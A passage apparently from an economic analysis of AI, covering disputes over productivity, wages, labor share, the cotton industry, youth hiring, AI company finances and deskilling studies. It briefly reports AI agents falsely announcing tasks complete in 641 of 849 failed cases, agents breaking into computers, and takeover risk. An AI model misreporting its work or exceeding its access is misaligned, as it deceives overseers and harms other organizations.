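The other assumption is that companies are short-sighted about what their workers contribute. Gans saw no evidence of this and cited an example from Acemoglu and Johnson's own book. Some AI experts had said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hospitals kept training them, and demand for radiologists rose, because a full diagnosis took judgment that the machines lacked.

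Gans is persuasive about productivity, and better AI has strengthened his case. In his 2021 column, Acemoglu granted that "truly spectacular" AI might create enough new demand for labor to offset the jobs it replaced. But automation can be profitable for a firm and still wasteful for society. Suppose that, before tax, a worker costs $50,000 and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. Using the machine wastes $5,000. With a 25% tax on labor and a 5% tax on equipment, close to the US rates Acemoglu cites, the worker costs the firm $62,500 and the machine $57,750. The firm saves $4,750 by buying the machine. So-so automation can therefore spread even if every manager is far-sighted.

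Radiologists kept their jobs because machines couldn't do all of their work. Machines can now do more of it, so the example is less reassuring than it was when Gans wrote. Still, jobs have disappeared more slowly than even Gans expected. He thought employment in remote customer service would soon start to fall fairly rapidly, but in August 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that customer service employment had barely changed in recent years and that there was little sign of wide AI adoption outside coding.

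Gans and Acemoglu also disagree about when to act. In their exchange of October 2026, as Gans describes it, Acemoglu wanted "walls on use" that would confine AI to safe areas, much as laboratories confine dangerous pathogens. Gans objected that this would stop people from discovering what AI is good for and leave experimentation to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies have learned to do with people's faults. That seems sensible for faulty hiring software or a badly designed tutor, but it wouldn't work for takeover, because people would have lost the power to correct the problem.

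### Cheaper goods

Workers can gain from automation even if their pay falls. The economist David Friedman observes that someone whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $500 could buy twice as much as before if everything cost a quarter of what it used to. He thinks goods will become cheaper for everyone, including displaced workers, as machines take over more kinds of work.

This depends on prices falling for the things people buy. Robots can't make more land in the middle of a city, so rents may not fall at all. Suppose the same worker used to spend $300 on rent and $700 on everything else. If rent stays the same and everything else falls to a quarter of its price, the same home and goods cost $475, and the worker is barely better off on $500. If the worker had spent $400 on rent and $600 on everything else, they would cost $550, and the worker would be worse off.

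Friedman recognizes several of these difficulties. Farming's share of the labor force fell from about half to just over 1% in a little more than a century, with no apparent effect on overall employment rates. He thinks AI may bring changes of that kind in a decade, which would leave many people substantially worse off. He also expects income to shift from people who have only their labor to people with savings.

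Friedman quotes an example from David Ricardo in which a farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead. If the horses produce more than the fifty men, the farmer gains by switching, and the men lose unless the extra income is enough to employ them as well. Ricardo thought the danger was limited in practice because such discoveries came gradually, which is less reassuring if Friedman is right about the speed of AI.

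### Nordhaus's estimate

Some of the best evidence that the gains will spread comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology since the Second World War. The rest mostly reached other people, largely through lower prices. NBER, the research organization that issued his paper, summarizes the method in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

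In Nordhaus's calculation, innovators capture about 7% of the value of an innovation in the first year, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the product. If an invention is worth $100 million a year to society, the innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the tenth. The invention stays useful after that, so the innovator's share of its total value is much smaller than 7%.

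The share of the gains that companies keep varies a great deal between industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part, whereas better weather forecasting is public knowledge and benefits everyone. Nordhaus thought that computer and internet firms might keep even less than average, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. In the late 1990s, the value of those firms rose by nearly $6 trillion, as if investors expected entrepreneurs to keep about 90% of the gains. Nordhaus's estimates supported an increase of only $400 billion. High share prices for AI companies are therefore weak evidence that those companies will keep the gains from AI.

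Developers of leading AI models may keep much of the value they create, as drug makers do, or little of it, as weather forecasters do. Training a leading model takes expensive computing power, which keeps rivals out. But if free models are only nine months behind the best, as Cowen said some people claim, developers' profits could shrink faster than Nordhaus's figure of 20% a year.

His estimate is a strong objection to the idea that a few developers will end up with most of the value of AI, but a much weaker answer to Acemoglu's worry about workers. The 98% that innovators don't keep includes savings made by the companies that buy AI, as well as benefits to customers. An insurance company that buys AI and lays off half its claims staff may keep the savings for its shareholders until competition forces its prices down, which could take a long time if it has few competitors.

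A small share of an enormous sum can also be a fortune. If AI created a hypothetical $10 trillion of value a year, 2.2% of it would be $220 billion, and a handful of companies might divide most of that. The public could receive nearly all of the benefit while those companies still became rich enough to influence governments. Myerson (2026) similarly worries in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI's promise of higher productivity may come with a concentration of global power that undermines vital political institutions.

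### How long the gains took to spread

Over the long run, the historical record supports the optimists. Wages in industrial countries are many times what they were before mechanization, and few people would want to go back. But British workers waited generations for their share of the gains from the Industrial Revolution, and American workers did not gain quickly from electricity either. In Gans's account of Acemoglu and Johnson's history, electric factories created many new jobs for engineers, clerks, managers and machine operators, but the first four decades of the twentieth century were not great for workers. The benefits spread widely only after the Second World War, when someone who had started work at 20 in 1900 would have been at least 65.

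Politics also affected the result. The postwar gains came when labor unions were strong. Political institutions turned against unions in the 1970s and 1980s, and growth in new kinds of work dwindled. Acemoglu dates the stagnation of median American wages to the 1980s. Gans accepts much of this history. He is optimistic about AI itself but remains "intensely worried" about how political and business institutions make their choices.

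Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50%, 60% or 70% of people were jobless and felt dispensable. If he is right, a fast enough loss of jobs could destroy the institutions that spread the gains from earlier machines. This is a reasonable fear about very capable AI, but nothing like it has happened yet, so it too is a forecast.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's middle position

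Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will change society enormously, but not that the change has to be fast, which people who expect enormous change often assume. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations can change will limit the effects. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and rejected the habit of treating it as a separate species.

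Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Skeptics answer that the delay comes from clinical trials, which take years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but think most skeptics stop there. They ask whether better institutions could test drugs faster and just as safely. They reason similarly about risks, and favor many kinds of defense in addition to aligning the models. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected.

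Those who expect the gains to spread differ from the takeover camp mainly about recursive self-improvement. They take the possibility seriously but think most tests measure the wrong thing. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Research also involves choosing a worthwhile question and recognizing a poor result, which have no simple check.

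Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). An AI agent worked for six days on the same open problems as two human research teams, and the human authors then reviewed its papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre", and the other complained that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful ones existed.

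The result is useful but preliminary, because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers judged work on problems they had just studied themselves. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer one of the newest models. The same review reports that when agents running ten different models failed at a task, they still announced that the work was complete in 641 of 849 cases. This is a reason to doubt both that agents can replace researchers soon and that people can rely on what agents report.

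Slow institutions protect against some dangers better than others. A hospital that takes five years to approve an AI system delays both the system's benefits and the loss of jobs. But an AI agent can break into another company's computers without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by emphasizing resilience, since well-defended computers are harder to break into. They still need to show that defenses can improve as quickly as AI does.

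### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give a small chance of disaster. Much of it comes down to questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. **How soon could AI carry out AI research without people?** Lifland and colleagues say probably in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, and accepted papers would count heavily against their position.
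2. **Can developers control very capable agents?** If better training and monitoring put an end to the break-ins, the case for putting takeover first would be much weaker. It would be stronger if the incidents grew more serious despite those efforts.
3. **How much does AI raise productivity across whole firms?** Large gains for programmers don't settle this, since most firms do many other things. Gans expects large gains, while Acemoglu still expects fairly small ones.
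4. **How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading developers?** The faster they do, the more relevant Nordhaus's 2.2% is to AI.
5. **Will there be enough work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines?** Earlier gains reached workers largely through new jobs. If AI can do most of the new jobs too, workers will depend on cheaper goods, savings or government payments.
6. **Can people undo the everyday harms once they notice them?** Gans's preference for fixing problems as they appear depends on a yes. A no would give critics such as Acemoglu their best reason for acting early, and it would weaken the claim that only takeover is permanent.

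## Who receives the gains: wages, profits and ownership

Automation's effect on workers' pay depends on how much it raises output and what share of that output still goes to workers. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo built a model around these two quantities, and much of the research on machines and wages uses it.

In the model, production is a list of tasks. In an example from NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a shirt company has to design, knit and process its shirts, keep accounts and make sales, and it can give each task to people or to machines. If it buys a knitting machine, the knitters lose that work, which is the displacement effect. Shirts also become cheaper, so the company sells more and hires more designers and salespeople, which is the productivity effect. Demand for labor changes by the productivity effect minus the displacement effect.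 The company may also create new jobs, such as programming the knitting machine, which would add to demand.

Automation always lowers the labor share in this model, because income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines. But workers' total pay is output multiplied by the labor share, so it can still rise if output grows enough. The table starts with an output of 100 and a labor share of 60%, and compares weak and strong automation.

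| | Output | Labor share | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Weak automation | 103 | 57% | 58.7 | 44.3 |
| Strong automation | 120 | 54% | 64.8 | 55.2 |

In the weak case, Acemoglu and Johnson's so-so automation, output grows by 3%. It would have to grow by about 5.3% to make up for the lower labor share, so workers' total income falls. In the strong case, the labor share falls twice as far, but output grows by 20%. Workers need 11.1% growth to break even, so their total income rises.

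When Acemoglu wrote *Harms of AI* in 2021, it was reasonable to expect so-so automation from AI. The AI of late 2026 is much more capable, which weakens the claim that pay must fall, but not the claim that the labor share will fall. In the table, the labor share is lowest under the type of automation that raises pay the most, where owners gain 38% and workers gain 8%.

Very strong AI could still lower pay by doing nearly all the work. If output tripled from 100 to 300 and the labor share fell to 15%, workers would get 45. David Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, "there would be no demand for labor" (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

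High output per worker doesn't guarantee high wages. The wage an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal productivity of labor. A warehouse full of robots may ship ten times as much per employee as it used to and still have no use for another employee. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation widens the gap between average and marginal productivity, and that new tasks for people narrow it.

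In a survey of the research, Restrepo found wide qualitative support for the displacement effect, meaning that studies mostly agree on its direction but not necessarily on its size.

### Cotton, wages and the labor share in Britain

Two waves of machines in the British cotton industry had opposite effects on weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The new spinning machines put cottage spinners out of work, but they also produced large amounts of cheap yarn that had to be woven. Nobody had yet built a profitable weaving machine, so demand for handloom weavers soared, and many former spinners took up weaving.

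From the late 1790s, weavers earned more than building laborers for about 20 years. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), describes the difference as a rent on a skill that had become scarce. He also argues that these higher earnings helped destroy the trade, because the more a weaver earned, the more a manufacturer could save by replacing him. That made even a poor machine worth building. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 carried thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. It barely covered its costs, but it competed because factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, pay women less than weavers earned, and prepare the thread on another new machine.

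Horrocks's loom was so-so automation at first, but looms were faster than good weavers by the 1820s and about three times as fast by 1860. They nearly ruined a trade that had gained from an earlier machine. Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, more than halved between 1806 and 1820, while Allen dates the collapse to the 1820s.

Something similar could happen to programmers who check AI-written code. Cheap code has made their work more valuable, just as cheap yarn once made weaving more valuable. If their pay rises, so does the reward for automating the checking.

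The figures for the whole British economy are harder to interpret than those for the weavers. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The labor share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and the profit share more than doubled. But between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, and by 1900 the labor share was back where it had started. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

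Allen's explanation is mainly economic. New technology raised the demand for machines and buildings, so the return on capital climbed from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and eventually the country had enough capital for wages to keep pace with productivity. In his account, the unequal gains funded the investment that eventually ended the inequality. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on workers' lack of power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law kept workers from bargaining collectively.

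A long gap between output and wages under AI might close without much political change if Allen is right, but it might not if Acemoglu and Johnson are right. The British record can't easily settle the question because investment, voting rights and union rights all grew during the nineteenth century. Allen's mechanism also requires that more capital make workers more valuable, as a second power loom did for a weaver who could run two at once, but more data centers may do little for people whose tasks AI already performs.

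Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, doubts that the labor share fell at all. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of British output, which put the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at about 38%. Real wages rose 18% when measured with Allen's own cost-of-living index, so they still lagged output per worker, but by less than in Allen's estimates.

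Crafts's more important correction concerns prices. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for 10 shillings, and she is paid 6. New machines let her make 20 yards, but the price of cloth halves, so the day's cloth still sells for 10 shillings and she is still paid 6. Her share is 60% both times. She makes twice as much cloth but can't buy any more bread, because only cloth has become cheaper. The gain has gone to the people who buy cloth. Something like this happened in Britain, where the price of exports such as cotton textiles fell rapidly. After measuring wages against the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts found that the labor share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also grew, but that increase came out of the landowners' share.

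Crafts concluded that economists who want a historical case of technology badly hurting labor's share "must look elsewhere". He seems to have the better data, and his argument about prices is sound. Real wages did grow slowly, although some estimates are more optimistic, and nobody seriously disputes what happened to the weavers. But the British case is weak evidence that owners take a growing share at workers' expense. It is also a poor guide to fast automation, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830.

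The recent past provides better evidence of harm. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. Wages fell relative to other groups' among those that had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. They attribute 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to this relative decline. The estimate covers differences in pay among workers, so it doesn't measure how much income moved from workers to owners. It also comes from an observational study.

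### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The researchers divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

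Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, the two most exposed groups employed about 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest. Workers with more experience showed no comparable gap.

Employers were hiring fewer beginners, and the rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell. Base salaries hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and stock. Youth employment declined mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and was flat or rising where they use it more as a helper. This pattern fits the task model and supports Acemoglu's view that the kind of AI matters.

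It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to need a college degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated decline for the most exposed group shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. This adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the payroll sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, but the difference in the survey was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

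Iscenko and Millet (2026) called AI a flawed explanation for the gap, which was then reported as 16%. One rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the estimate barely changed. They also note that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But that boom had reversed by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward. AI probably explains part of the gap, but how much is uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to call their figures causal.

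Studies from other countries show a similar drop in hiring and disagree about the reason:

- **Britain.** SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs there as well as in the United States.
- **France.** The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
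- **Canada.** A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Other Canadian research helps explain the last result. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work, while people in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as others do. But it traced the rise in their unemployment risk back to 2019, before ChatGPT. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the worst deterioration among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where a chatbot can do little of the job, so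 something besides AI must be hurting them. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

None of these studies detects a shift of income from workers to owners. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and the pay of those who have jobs has hardly changed. So far, the people who have visibly lost out are young people whom employers would have hired a few years ago.

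The productivity effect is also hard to see. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, in which 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. Only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. The French treasury (DG Trésor) judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it is too early to determine the total effect on jobs, because adoption is still modest and the studies cover too short a period.

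### The American labor share and stock ownership

Labor's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. That was the lowest since the series began in 1947, down from above 60% at the start of the century. The decline fits the weak version of the critics' claim, in which workers get a smaller share of a larger total. But most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can't have caused that part. Earlier automation, the growth of very large firms or competition from imports may have caused it.

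A falling labor share would matter less if workers owned the companies, but stock ownership is concentrated among the rich. Although 58% of American families held some stock in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, most held it through retirement accounts. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of households held about 87% of the stock that households own, and the poorer half held about 1%. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of that stock and ownership shares stayed the same, the average gain would be about $65,000 per household in the richest tenth and about $150 per household in the poorer half.

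This is the best evidence that AI could widen inequality even if nobody's pay fell. AI would only have to raise profits by more than investors already expect. AI companies wouldn't have to behave badly, and workers wouldn't have to lose their jobs.

### Revenue, profit and market value

People who call AI companies enormously rich and people who say they lose money on everything can quote figures from the same week, usually because they are using different measures. Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after costs. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what investors think future profits are worth.

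Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has very high revenue and market value but is not yet steadily profitable. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that lenders can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually grows when a company becomes more valuable, so it is weak evidence of financial trouble.

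OpenAI is further from making a profit. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Neither company was making an operating profit from its customers in the autumn of 2026. This doesn't prove that selling AI is a bad business, because both companies pay for research that they hope will earn money later.

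Shareholders can gain regardless of a company's quarterly results. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the price rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A 1% stake was then worth $17.5 billion on paper.

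That wealth depends on a forecast. To earn investors 5% a year on $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would eventually need profits of about $87 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue was $68 billion a year. Investors must therefore expect it to grow substantially and to collect large rents, which it can do only if rivals don't force its prices down. Nordhaus's comparison with the internet boom of the 1990s suggests that investors have been wrong about such forecasts before. They also change their minds quickly. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above that price by December 4, according to two Fortune articles.

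The listing did little to spread ownership. The public bought roughly a twentieth of the company, based on the 18 billion or so shares implied by a value of $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price. Founders, employees and earlier investors, including Google and Amazon, held nearly all the rest. Ordinary savers can now buy shares, and many will own some through index funds and pensions, but most of the early gain went to people and companies that invested when the public couldn't.

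AI has already enriched the owners of at least one leading developer, but the developers have yet to show that they can keep much of what customers pay as profit. The critics' second step is that AI moves income to owners. The evidence does not yet support this if it refers to profits at these companies, but it does if it refers to owners' wealth, as long as share prices hold.

### Chip makers and customers

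Much of the developers' money goes to suppliers. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is eleven times what it raised in its listing. Data center operators get a large part of such spending and pass some of it on to chipmakers.

Chip makers have made the profits that developers lack. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar. That looks like economic rent, because Nvidia would presumably keep making chips for much less. It supports what Acemoglu told Cowen about chip makers. Such rent can disappear when competitors catch up or demand weakens, and investors have worried that it will. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost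 a quarter of its value over October and November 2026.

The demand for chips also raises prices for people who never use AI. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 because data centers have bought up so much memory (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). At that rate, a family that replaces two $300 phones would pay about $174 extra.

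Users are probably gaining more than anyone else now, though nobody has a good measure of how much. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and while OpenAI spends more than it earns, its investors cover part of the cost of serving them. A student who gets free help with statistics receives something valuable that appears in no company's profits and hardly at all in national income. Users could gain less if AI companies have to stop losing money, because the companies would then need to charge more, show more advertising or spend less on each user.

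Businesses that buy AI are the least studied group, and perhaps the most important for the critics' argument. If competition makes them pass their savings on, customers gain, as Friedman and Nordhaus would expect. But Genre and Parpais found that over the next three years the French firms expect greater productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment, with no significant fall in their selling prices. If those expectations proved correct, the savings would go to owners, or to the remaining workers if they could bargain for higher pay.

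Those are only expectations, and a firm rarely predicts that its rivals will force it to cut prices. A manufacturer in 1790s Lancashire might not have predicted it either, but the price of cloth fell anyway. A business with few competitors may be right in its forecast, though.

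## Whether AI use erodes skill

AI can do part of a job well and leave the worker worse at the rest of it. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu built a small model of this problem, in which a job has two tasks and doing one keeps a person good at the other. For example, a loan officer reads applicants' files and decides who gets a loan. She learned to recognize risky applicants by reading hundreds of files.

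Suppose she splits her day evenly between the two tasks and gets through one batch of applications, which counts as an output of 1. The bank then buys an AI that reads and summarizes the files, so she can spend the whole day on decisions and could get through two batches. But her judgment gets worse because she no longer reads files. She loses a fraction β of her productivity at deciding and gets through 2(1 − β) batches. The AI costs c per batch, which leaves 1 − c of each batch's value. Net output is therefore 2(1 − β)(1 − c).

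If c is 0.4 and her judgment doesn't suffer, output rises from 1 to 1.2. If she loses 10% of her productivity, output still rises, to 1.08. If she loses 20%, output falls to 0.96. The bank is better off with the AI only if she loses less than a sixth of her productivity.

The bank might adopt the AI even in the last case. The officer's judgment is still sharp in the first month, so output is 1.2 and the bank sees no sign of the coming loss. If she is 20% worse at both tasks by the time output has fallen to 0.96, going back to doing everything by hand would cut output further, to 0.8, until she recovered. So the bank keeps the AI, although it would have done better never to buy it. The loss may also fall on another bank, because an officer who changes jobs takes her weaker judgment with her.

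Acemoglu was writing about the AI of 2021. A cheaper AI can make up for a larger loss of skill, as the model's net output shows:

| Cost of the AI (c) | No skill loss | 10% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 0.95 |

If AI now does the first task for much less than it would have in 2021, a 20% loss no longer makes it a bad purchase. But more capable AI may also increase the loss by taking over more of the work that kept people in practice. If AI can also make the loan decisions, the officer's judgment no longer affects the bank's output, but the bank no longer needs the officer either.

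In the model, a loss of skill can outweigh the savings. Whether it does in practice depends on the size of β, which few studies measure. Most address the simpler question of whether people get worse at the task the machine has taken over.

### Pilots, drivers and accountants

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call aviation the best-established precedent. They cite 2014 work by Casner and colleagues on pilots who fly with a lot of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become worse at keeping track of what was happening, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. This is quite close to Acemoglu's model, because the autopilot did the flying and the pilots' judgment suffered.

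Research on satellite navigation also suggests that relying on a tool can erode skill. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, and their memory declined faster over three years. People with a poor sense of direction probably use navigation more to begin with, which could explain the worse memory but less obviously explains the faster decline.

Accountants provide a clearer case of deskilling at work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team of a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, and the system wasn't AI, but the accountants had once known how to do the work and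 forgot after years of automation.

Some evidence about technology in general is also reassuring. A review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because healthy people find technology easier to use. People can also stay mentally sharp but lose a particular skill, such as closing a set of accounts.

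### Colonoscopy in Poland and Japan

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI itself erodes professional skill. In late 2021, four Polish medical centers began using an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen during an examination, turning it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

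Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since plausible values for the fall ranged from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the same time, on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends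 examining the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Those data would have helped show whether the doctors were rushing.

Another result from the same study casts some doubt on the deskilling explanation. With the tool on, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if the tool helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel the tool's benefit, or the patients or working conditions changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The number of advanced growths per examination also stayed the same.

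Three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose an ability. The doctors may instead have fallen into the habit of waiting for the tool to mark things. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when such a tool was on. This habit could still seriously harm a patient, but a doctor could presumably break it faster than relearn a lost skill.

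A longer study in Japan found no decline in doctors' detection of adenomas without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The analysis covered more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even without the tool, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered a single center and left out beginners, and that the research team included developers of an AI system. The Japanese study, like the Polish one, was observational.

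The Japanese study is better evidence of long-term effects, because it followed doctors for three years and had no sudden change like the Polish suspension. It doesn't rule out deskilling in other hospitals, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that this kind of AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learning from an AI that gives answers

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can run randomized trials with them. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. One group of students used a plain chatbot, and another used a guided tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than students without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower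 than students who had never had it, while the tutor group did about as well as those students.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful. The plain chatbot let students produce right answers without learning how to find them. The guided tutor avoided the loss but produced no detectable gain, which is disappointing for a tool that more than doubled practice scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that the tutor was the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Other schools and companies could therefore copy it fairly easily. The trial covered particular math topics and used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

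Shen and Tamkin ran a smaller trial at Anthropic with 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). All of them could search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Lenharo. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, and using AI had not saved them a significant amount of time.

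Errors matter because a programmer who lets AI write code still has to check it. If this makes her worse at checking code, that is the kind of loss Acemoglu's β represents. But the trial was small and tested people on one library soon after they first used it, so it doesn't show that they would still have been behind after a month of using the library at work. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

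Consultants at BCG, a large management consultancy, also did better work with AI without learning much from it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly gave some of them ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it, while the others learned to use ordinary online resources. Each consultant then got two 90-minute data science tasks normally given to specialists. Those with ChatGPT beat the others by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Some ChatGPT users who already knew a little coding did as well as professional data scientists in coding and statistics.

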